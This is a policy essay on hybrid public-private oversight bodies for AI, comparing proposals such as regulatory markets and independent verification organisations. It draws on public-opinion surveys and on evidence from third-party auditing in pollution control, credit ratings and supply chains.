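# Public-Private Oversight Bodies for AI When Government and Industry Are Both Distrusted

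## What is a hybrid oversight body, and what is it meant to fix?

A hybrid oversight body is an organisation outside government that the state has empowered, licensed or otherwise recognised to check companies. American stock exchanges, which police their own member firms under a federal supervisor, are a long-standing example. Others are the private testing firms that approve medical devices for sale in the European Union, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Governments have usually turned to such bodies when they lacked the staff or knowledge to inspect an industry themselves and were unwilling to let the industry inspect itself.

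Proposals to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in this way date from about 2019, and several US states enacted versions of them in 2026. Much of their appeal comes from doubt about the two obvious overseers, government and industry. Fathom, a US non-profit that promotes the idea, argues in its June 2026 essay *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government is too slow for the technology and that industry cannot credibly assess itself. It proposes a licensed private third party instead. But somebody has to appoint, fund and correct that third party, and the main candidates are again the state and the industry.

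### From state inspector to private seal

Existing arrangements differ in how much of the regulating the state does itself. Under direct regulation, a public agency writes the rules, inspects firms and punishes offenders. Under co-regulation, the state sets goals or holds powers in reserve, while a private body writes the detailed rules or enforces them. Under self-regulation, the industry both writes and enforces the rules, as in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where a trade association sets rules for its own members. Many real systems fall between these types. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* recounts that after the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission but also recognised the exchanges as self-regulatory organisations beneath it.

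Third-party certification has no fixed place on this scale. Certifiers check whether a product or company meets a standard, and the law determines how much their finding matters. The Marine Stewardship Council's seafood label is near the private end because fisheries choose whether to adopt its private standard. In the EU, manufacturers of certain products cannot sell them without a certificate from a notified body, which is a certifier designated by a member state. This is close to direct regulation, except that the inspector works for a private firm.

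The political scientists and lawyers who study these arrangements have a notation for them. Older accounts of regulation had two parties, a regulator (R) and a target (T). Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, put an intermediary (I) between them, so that R → T becomes R → I → T. The intermediary can itself be a chain. The US Food and Drug Administration uses private auditors to inspect food imports alongside its own staff, and it empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors, which means to recognise them formally as fit for the work. Written out in full, the chain runs:

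state → accreditor → certifier → company → public

Each party in the chain vouches for the next. The public comes last and relies on the seal without having hired, paid or met anyone who produced it. Somebody has to vouch for the accreditor too, so the chain has no natural beginning. In practice, it starts with a public agency or a body whose reputation people accept.

Regulators accept this extra distance because an intermediary can offer things they lack, such as inspectors on the ground, specialist knowledge, independence from the company or from politicians, and sometimes a better reputation among the people affected. Few intermediaries offer all of these. A firm that knows an industry well has often learned it by working for that industry, which can make it less independent.

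### Two deficits and a market

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest argument for applying this model to AI. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would oversee. They released a first version as a preprint in December 2019. Their argument rests on two shortfalls in how governments now approach AI.

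They call one of these the technical deficit. Legislators can write that an AI system must be unbiased, robust or explainable, but they struggle to turn those words into tests, especially as the systems change. Most governments have therefore left the detail to standards organisations, which Hadfield and Clark argue have so far supplied mainly procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, a business adopts a policy and objectives such as fairness, assesses impacts against them and keeps records. The business chooses the objectives and how to measure them, so the technical question is left to the company.

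The democratic deficit would remain even if the standards bodies did better. Hadfield and Clark compare AI with steamboat boilers, for which a private body, the Franklin Institute, wrote safety standards in 1836. Nobody wanted boilers to explode, so engineers could settle the matter among themselves. Bias in hiring or lending is different. A 2021 ISO technical report offers statistical measures of it, but choosing between them partly determines who gets the job or the loan, and societies normally argue over that in legislatures and courts. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the resulting standards. The public also has to pay to read the documents, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them. More open committees would not satisfy Hadfield and Clark, because the members would still not be accountable to voters.

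China complicates the first half of this argument, as Hadfield and Clark discuss at some length. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. A state body produced those figures quickly, so governments can write numerical tests for AI. But it is unknown whether the tests make the systems any safer, and Chinese officials can see more of what companies do than Western regulators can.

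Hadfield and Clark's remedy is the regulatory market. Government sets an outcome, either a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators, which must each show that their methods achieve that outcome. Every company in the scheme must hire one of these regulators and may switch to another. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements, monitors the company and can penalise it, while government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short. Because the licence fixes the required quality, the regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to draw investment and engineers into oversight technology. They also expect the state to have less to do, since it might supervise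 five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

The scheme depends heavily on government being able to see outcomes. Car crashes are frequent enough to count, but Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, which the scheme is meant to prevent from ever happening. To be licensed, a private regulator would need testing that justifies "high confidence" that a model can withstand such misuse, and an expert group at the licensing agency would decide what that phrase means. The group would judge the testing methods because there would be no outcomes to count. The state would therefore need much of the expertise it lacks, although that lack was the reason for the scheme, and appointed specialists would make many of the value judgements. Hadfield and Clark concede that government would still have to recruit technical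 staff and that no design can make up for a lack of political will. They also accept that where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, there may be too few customers to keep several regulators in business.

The market has not formed by itself either. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes an April 2024 expert workshop that found licensing systems, insurance and government capacity all needed further work. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* summarises another workshop, held nearly two years later, where speakers still saw too little demand from industry for independent checks.

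### Private governance and IVOs

Two later proposals build on the regulatory market. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites Hadfield and Clark's work as one of his largest inspirations but makes the scheme voluntary. A developer that opts in and passes yearly audits is protected from tort claims (civil suits over injury or loss) arising from other people's misuse of its models, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private bodies write the standards. A government commission licenses them, mainly on technical competence, and has no broad power to make rules. To deter lax certification, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, and every company it had certified would then lose its protection. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball calls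 revocation a blunt instrument, and a commission might well hesitate to use it against a certifier that covered half the industry. His version also gives up part of Hadfield and Clark's remedy for the democratic deficit, because no public authority has to define the outcome at the start.

Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, turned his proposal into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The private bodies in it are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's current account, government again sets the safety outcomes and the IVOs work out how to test for them. Fathom wants participation to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent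 Verification Organizations*, give the IVO a narrower job. It would check a particular system, in a particular use, against requirements somebody else has written, and would have no say over which risks deserve regulation. On that reading, an IVO is a certifier with less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, which also writes rules and imposes penalties.

### Five design choices

Five questions bring out such differences: who sets the standard, who selects the certifier, who pays, who checks the certifier, and who is liable for the certifier's mistakes. An invented case shows why each one matters. Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a chatbot that tells people at night whether their symptoms need an ambulance. The law allows the chatbot to miss no more than one true emergency in a thousand, and a private certifier must confirm that it meets this limit before Larkfield can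 sell it.

The legislature sets the legal limit, but whoever designs the test sets much of the standard that chatbots must meet in practice. Suppose the certifier gives a chatbot 200 emergencies and passes it if it misses none. A chatbot that misses one emergency in a hundred, ten times the legal limit, has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing. The designer also decides whether the 200 cases include small children, or callers who describe chest pain in poor English.

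If Larkfield selects its certifier from a list of three, it has an incentive to find out which one uses 200 cases and which uses 5,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. An agency could instead assign the certifier or draw one by lot.

Who pays the inspector is a separate question from who chooses it, although the same party often does both. Larkfield can pay for its inspection without paying an inspector it has chosen. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator then assigns the IVO and pays it. Taxpayers could also pay, but the certifier's income would then depend on the next government budget.

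The most direct way to check whether the certifier's passes were deserved is a back-check, in which someone else repeats the inspection. An agency buys the certified chatbot and tests it on new cases that neither Larkfield nor the certifier has seen. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the supervising body review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes evaluations and those that have drawn credible complaints. If nobody does this, the first sign of a bad certificate is likely to be a patient who waited at home when they needed care.

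The patient's family might then sue Larkfield or the certifier for the harm, but the certificate might shield the company. Under Ball's proposal, the shield would not block the suit against Larkfield, because it covers misuse by others and the patient used the chatbot as Larkfield intended. If the certifier could be held liable, it would have a reason to be strict even if no supervisor noticed its mistakes.

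The four proposals answer the questions as follows.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set technical requirements | Private bodies | Government sets outcomes; IVOs devise the tests | A separate standards body |
| Who selects the certifier | The company | The company | Usually the company, from a licensed list | An independent fund administrator |
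| Who pays | The company | Usually the company | Usually the company | Companies, through a common fund |
| Who checks the certifier | Government, by auditing results | A government commission | The licensing authority | A designation and oversight body |
| Who is liable for errors | Left to new legal rules | Developer shielded from claims over others' misuse; a negligent certifier risks its licence | Legal benefits for verified companies | An IVO repeats unsupported work at its own expense and can lose its status |

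The entries for Ball and Fathom on who selects and pays the overseer are based on AI Frontiers, which objects to these schemes mainly because developers would typically do both.

### Capture, shortage of money and legitimacy

Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift away from the public's interests and towards those of the parties it oversees. In 1971, the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. Capture has since become an easy accusation. Carpenter and Moss (2013) set a stricter test, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. Regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs to say what the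 public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one place to find it is in the statutes that elected legislators have passed and courts have upheld.

Capture is also a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when regulation does the public more harm than good, and weak when regulation still benefits the public, but less than it could. They suspect that nearly all regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. The distinction matters for policy because a weakly captured inspector is still better than none.

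The strict test can miss real influence, because intent is hard to prove and sometimes absent. Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that many of today's AI evaluators share friends, career histories and assumptions with the staff of the companies they examine. Those ties could soften the evaluators' judgement even if nobody at the companies tried to influence them. The broad definition is therefore good enough for describing the danger, but a claim that capture has happened in a given case should have to meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

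An intermediary also creates more places where capture can occur. A company can win over the certifier instead of the regulator, which is easier if it can choose among several certifiers. Certifiers can lobby the regulator for rules that increase demand for their services, or that let them review documents at a desk instead of visiting the site. The state can also dominate a certifier, for instance by setting one up to give the appearance of action. People who distrust government have as much reason to worry about this as others have to worry about capture by industry.

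Underfunding can cause many of the same failures. If the certifier passes Larkfield's faulty chatbot, it may have wanted to please a client, or it may have had money for 200 test cases when it needed 5,000. Hadfield and Clark cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes was badly short of resources, according to repeated reports from government inspectors. The two problems need different remedies, and fixing one can worsen the other. Fees from industry relieve a shortage of money, but they can also make the overseer dependent on the companies that pay them.

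A body has legitimacy when those it governs and those it is meant to protect accept its right to decide. Doing the job well does not guarantee that acceptance, because the public mostly cannot see how well a certifier does its job. Before 2008, as Kalkar and colleagues recall, investors relied on top credit ratings for securities full of risky mortgages, and their confidence lasted until the housing market fell. Conversely, Larkfield's certifier could be scrupulous and half the country might still ignore its seal, because they dislike the government that issued the licence or the company that paid the fee.

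Performance and confidence therefore need separate evidence. Evidence of performance comes from back-checks, error rates and counts of harm, compared where possible with those for similar products that nobody inspected. Evidence of confidence comes from surveys and, better still, from observing whether people act on the seal. People can view an oversight body favourably before it has done any work. In Fathom's 2025 polling, reported by Kalkar and colleagues, 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO concept and 70 per cent considered it an important first step. No state had yet licensed an IVO, so the respondents were judging a description.

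## How far does the public distrust both governments and AI companies?

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. Sixty-seven per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Fifty-nine per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. The full results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that only 5 per cent had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the government, and 8 per cent in companies.

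Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year.

Public support for government regulation of AI is high despite low confidence in government. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80 per cent of 1,690 US adults would let the federal government block an AI system that posed a risk. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and only 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate.

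### Competence and motive

Pew asked whether government can regulate AI "effectively", which is mostly about competence, and whether companies will act "responsibly", which is mostly about motive. Because the two questions measure different things, the 67% and 59% figures don't show that Americans distrust government more.

Some polls come closer to separating doubts about competence from doubts about motive. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Fox News poll from January 2026 in which 36 per cent were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI. Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Forty-three per cent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15 per cent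 saw both motives equally. A third did not feel they knew enough to judge.

Whether people doubt an institution's competence or its honesty matters for hybrid oversight. A private certifier with good engineers could answer doubts about the government's competence. It would do little for people who think companies act in bad faith if the companies choose and pay the certifier. It also wouldn't reassure people who think the government is dishonest, since the government issues the licence.

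Many Americans seem to doubt the government's honesty as well as its skill. In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries whom they trusted to tell them the truth about generative AI (*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*, 2025).

| Per cent who trust each group to tell the truth about generative AI | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
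|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaders | 38 | not asked | 29 | 28 | 24 |
| CEOs | 54 | 83 | 33 | 32 | 27 |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 72 | 87 | 55 | 60 | 53 |

Whether Americans trust the government or AI companies less depends on the question. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans commissioned by Anthropic (2026) in late 2025, 20 per cent trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 15 per cent trusted AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found more trust in AI companies than in the government to use AI responsibly. People can reasonably think a company is better at handling the technology and still not want it to make the decisions.

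### Differences by country and party

Distrust of both sides is much less common in some countries than in others. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Most did, including 89 per cent in India and 74 per cent in Indonesia, but only 22 per cent in Greece did. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) asked about institutions in general and found that 64 per cent of people across 28 countries trusted business to do what is right, while 53 per cent trusted government. Its index of trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations averaged 66 in developing countries and 49 in developed ones. The case for an overseer that is neither government nor industry is therefore harder to make from public opinion in India than in the United States or Germany.

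Pew's surveys also show how much wording can change the result. In its 25-country survey, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI and 47 per cent did not. When Pew asked about confidence in "the U.S. government" in February 2026, only 25 per cent had at least "some" and 67 per cent did not. That confidence was already low in August 2024, before the 25-country survey, at 29 per cent. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from asking about trust in a country in one survey and confidence in a government in the other.

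Americans' distrust of government also shifts quickly when the presidency changes party. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, as Gottfried and colleagues report. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. Doubts about companies were almost equal across the two parties in 2024, but by 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence in them, compared with 53 per cent of Republicans. A licensing agency that answers to the president would probably lose the trust of one party's supporters and gain that of the other's after an election that changed the party in power, even if its work stayed the same.

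### How many people distrust both?

None of these percentages shows how many people distrust both government and companies, even though Pew asked the same respondents about each. In Pew's survey, 67% doubted the government and 59% doubted companies. The share who doubted both could be anywhere from 26%, if everyone who did not doubt the government doubted companies, to 59%, if everyone who doubted companies also doubted the government.

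| Of 100 adults | Doubt both | Doubt government only | Doubt companies only | Doubt neither, or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible overlap | 59 | 8 | 0 | 33 |
| The two doubts are unrelated | 40 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Smallest possible overlap | 26 | 41 | 33 | 0 |

The middle row gives the share of people who would doubt both if doubting the government made a person neither more nor less likely to doubt companies (0.67 × 0.59 ≈ 0.40). The true figure is probably higher, because distrust tends to cluster in the same people. Edelman (2025) found that people with a high sense of grievance trusted none of the four institutions it asked about, which include business and government, and did not trust AI either. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day at work and at home trusted every institution more than the public as a whole did. A reasonable guess is that between 40 and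 59 per cent of American adults doubt both, but finding the actual figure would require a cross-tabulation of Pew's raw answers.

By the same arithmetic, somewhere between 39 and 65 per cent of Democrats and between 14 and 53 per cent of Republicans distrust both sides. This could therefore be the majority view in both parties or in neither.

Counting trust instead of distrust gives a firmer result. If 5 per cent have high confidence in the government and 8 per cent in companies, at least 87 per cent have high confidence in neither, because at most 13 per cent can have high confidence in one or both. In Anthropic's survey, at least 65 per cent expressed trust in neither the federal government nor AI companies. These groups also include people who are undecided or mildly sceptical, whom an overseer might win over more easily than people who actively distrust both.

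### Whom would people trust instead?

Survey respondents usually favour independent experts. In Anthropic's survey, 43 per cent chose them, compared with 20 per cent each for the federal government and international bodies. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it proposes mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models, although the survey did not reflect well on AI companies. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48 per cent wanted the government to do it and 37 per cent wanted each company to. Support was almost equal for the government writing the rules (54 per cent) and for companies developing shared rules together (53 per cent). These answers are compatible with co-regulation as long as somebody outside the companies does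 the testing.

Trust in experts does not extend equally to the institutions that employ them. *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (Campus Technology, 2019) describes a survey in which university researchers were the group most trusted to build AI, at 50 per cent, just ahead of the US military. But in June 2026 only 38 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education, compared with 61 per cent for the military, 20 per cent for large technology companies and 9 per cent for Congress (Gallup, 2026). Non-profits have no great advantage either. Edelman's 28-country survey put trust in NGOs at 58 per cent, below trust in business.

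People also don't want experts to settle everything. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans wanted policy debates about AI to focus 57 per cent on science and 42 per cent on the public's values. An expert body that licenses AI systems would have to leave room for the public's values, or it would have the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) came close to asking about hybrid oversight by name in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues treat this as support for shared oversight, but managing an AI system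 is different from inspecting one. A respondent who wants government and industry to run AI together might have no view about certifiers.

Their regression also suggests that public-private partnerships appeal more to men and to people in high-income households. Men had about 2.6 times the odds of women of choosing such a partnership over "none of the above". People in households earning $100,000 or more had about 2.9 times the odds of those in households earning less than $25,000. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, but no more likely to choose a public-private one. If this pattern holds for real bodies, the people who care most about oversight would not be especially likely to support public-private ones.

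The most popular option can also change with the question. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 43 per cent of 2,840 registered voters said companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety, while 28 per cent chose the government and 26 per cent an independent third party. Two months later, 89 per cent of the adults in Verasight's June survey supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. These results need not conflict, because people can hold companies responsible for safety and still want someone else to check their systems.

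### Do certification labels raise trust?

A certificate is supposed to make people trust a company they would otherwise doubt, because they trust the certifier. Edelman's 2026 survey tested a rough equivalent. It asked people who trusted an online influencer what they would do if that person endorsed a company they distrusted. Between 57 and 62 per cent said they would trust the company or consider trusting it, depending on whether the subject was food or finance. About 15 per cent said they would stop trusting the influencer. Respondents were predicting their reactions to a hypothetical endorsement, but their answers suggest that a trusted endorser can increase trust in a distrusted company, at some risk to the endorser's own reputation.

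In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more, in a sample built to match the census, about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label raised both trust and willingness to use the system, especially where the stakes were high, which is also where a misleading label would do the most damage. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about the AI's performance. That is a serious limit for safety oversight, because certifiers are often there to check performance.

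An experiment that compares a label with no label cannot show whether people would recognise a bad label. Larkfield's chatbot could carry a certificate based on 200 test cases or one based on 5,000, and the two seals might look identical on a phone. To test whether people notice the difference, an experimenter would have to keep the seal the same and vary the inspection, such as the number of tests or who paid for them. If both certificates raised trust equally, companies would have an incentive to choose the cheaper inspection.

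### From a description to a real body

People who supported independent oversight in these surveys, like those who supported IVOs in Fathom's polling, were responding to a description rather than to an actual body with a director, a budget and a record of mistakes. Fathom also had an interest in the result, because it promotes IVOs.

Verasight's June survey suggests that fewer people take a side when asked about a specific dispute. Asked in general who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49 per cent chose the government, 16 per cent chose the companies, and 35 per cent were unsure. Asked about a dispute then under way between the government and Anthropic over the safety of a model, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with it to have an opinion, 30 per cent trusted the government more, and 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more. The questions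 differ in other ways too, but many of the people who stated a general preference seem to have known little about the parties involved.

Naming a proposal's source can also reduce support for it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned respondents to read a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, either with or without Senator Bernie Sanders named as its source. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it. Among Republicans, it was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it. The proposal did not concern certifiers, but the founders, funders and political sponsors of an IVO would also be publicly known.

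The choice of director could matter for the same reason. Edelman's 2026 survey classed 70 per cent of respondents as hesitant or unwilling to trust people who differ from them in values, background, sources of information or approach to social problems. Only 39 per cent of that group said they could trust an NGO led by someone different from them in these ways, compared with 69 per cent of other respondents. Whoever runs an AI oversight body will differ from a large part of the public in at least one of these ways.

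## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own inspector?

Suppose Larkfield's certifier discovers that the chatbot misses more emergencies than the law allows. Larkfield chose this certifier and pays it, and its business is worth $15 million to the certifier in future profit. If the certifier reports the failure, there is a 30 per cent chance that Larkfield will go elsewhere, so strictness has an expected cost of 0.3 × $15 million, or $4.5 million. Leniency costs the certifier nothing unless somebody finds out. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, strictness pays only when

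0.05 × penalty > $4.5 million

so the penalty has to exceed $90 million. "Penalty" here means everything the certifier would lose, including fines, its licence and its other clients.

The figures are invented, but with any figures, the penalty must exceed the gain from leniency divided by the chance of getting caught in order to deter leniency. As that chance falls, the necessary penalty soon exceeds what a certifier could pay. A firm worth $20 million can lose no more than that, however large the fine.

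A thorough inspection also costs more than a cursory one. If the difference is $1 million, the gain from leniency rises to $5.5 million and the necessary penalty to $110 million. Three reforms can bring it down:

- **Assignment.** If an agency assigns the certifier, Larkfield cannot dismiss it, and the $4.5 million drops out. But Larkfield might still negotiate the fee and hold back $2 million until it likes the result.
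- **A fixed fee.** If somebody else pays the certifier a fee set in advance, the $2 million drops out too. Only the $1 million saved by doing a poor job remains.
- **More back-checks.** If these raise the chance of getting caught from 5 to 20 per cent, the necessary penalty falls by three-quarters.

| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
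| Company chooses and pays | $5.5m | 5% | $110m |
| Company chooses and pays, more back-checks | $5.5m | 20% | $27.5m |
| Assigned certifier, negotiable fee | $3m | 5% | $60m |
| Assigned certifier, fixed fee | $1m | 5% | $20m |
| Assigned certifier, fixed fee, more back-checks | $1m | 20% | $5m |

A generous fixed fee also gives the certifier more to lose if it is caught skipping work. If assigned work earns it $1 million a year in profit, and it would lose ten years of that work if caught, it has $10 million at stake before any fine. Someone still has to do some checking, because otherwise the certifier can keep the extra money and skip the work anyway.

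### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested these reforms together in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state's more heavily polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

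Plants chose and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the reports, even though the scheme's rules looked strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use. Industry went to court to have the scheme abolished because the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

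The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half continued as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

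Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The back-checkers found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. The gap was wider for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, and back-checkers found 59 per cent. Auditors had also placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Back-checkers found 19 per cent in that band.

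Under the new system, the overall gap between auditors' and back-checkers' results shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still recorded too many plants as just below the particulate limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that chose them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

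Pollution fell as well, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Accurate reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those against plants less than 50 per cent over.

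Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each reform contributed because they had too few plants to test the reforms separately. Some would probably not work alone. An auditor paid a flat fee but still chosen by the plant would want a reputation for leniency, and an assigned auditor who faced no back-checks could collect the fee without doing the work. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at other such plants, perhaps because they now expected more checks. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

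The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reforms at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Two years may be too short a test, since back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors. Money raised for the study funded the central pool, so the experiment shows what happens when the inspected company does not pay. It does not show how well a compulsory levy on companies, like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose for IVOs, would work.

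### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two largest American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but now charge the companies that issue the bonds. Jiang and colleagues explain that Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so between those years the same bond could have one rating paid for by investors and another paid for by its issuer.

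*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's bond ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

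A higher rating can also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a 2014 paper, reports that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better and faster at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors. On this reading, the earlier ratings were too low. Issuers that pay for a rating may also give the agency more information, which could matter most for weaker borrowers, one of the groups where Jiang and colleagues found the increase. The 1974 switch shows that payment affected ratings, but not whether it made them worse.

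Later evidence points more towards bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite a study of one agency's ratings of complex debt securities, which found that the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side.

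The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for their own ratings. It argues that even for mortgage securities in the financial crisis, higher-rated products defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. But ratings can rank products correctly and still make all of them look too safe. A correct ranking is of little use when a certifier only passes or fails products and its pass mark is wrong.

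Charging the users instead brings a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which raters paid by investors favored their clients' financial positions. For example, an investor who already owns a bond would want it rated highly. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might notice it.

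### Who carries out the inspection

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected private standard for working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites the fire as a reason to ask what makes such auditors find or miss problems. The paper analyses nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers, conducted by one large auditing company for brands that wanted to know how their suppliers treated workers.

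Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand buying its goods paid. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. Who pays therefore explains only part of the variation. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors recheck the problems they noticed last time and gradually adopt management's point of view, even without a bribe.

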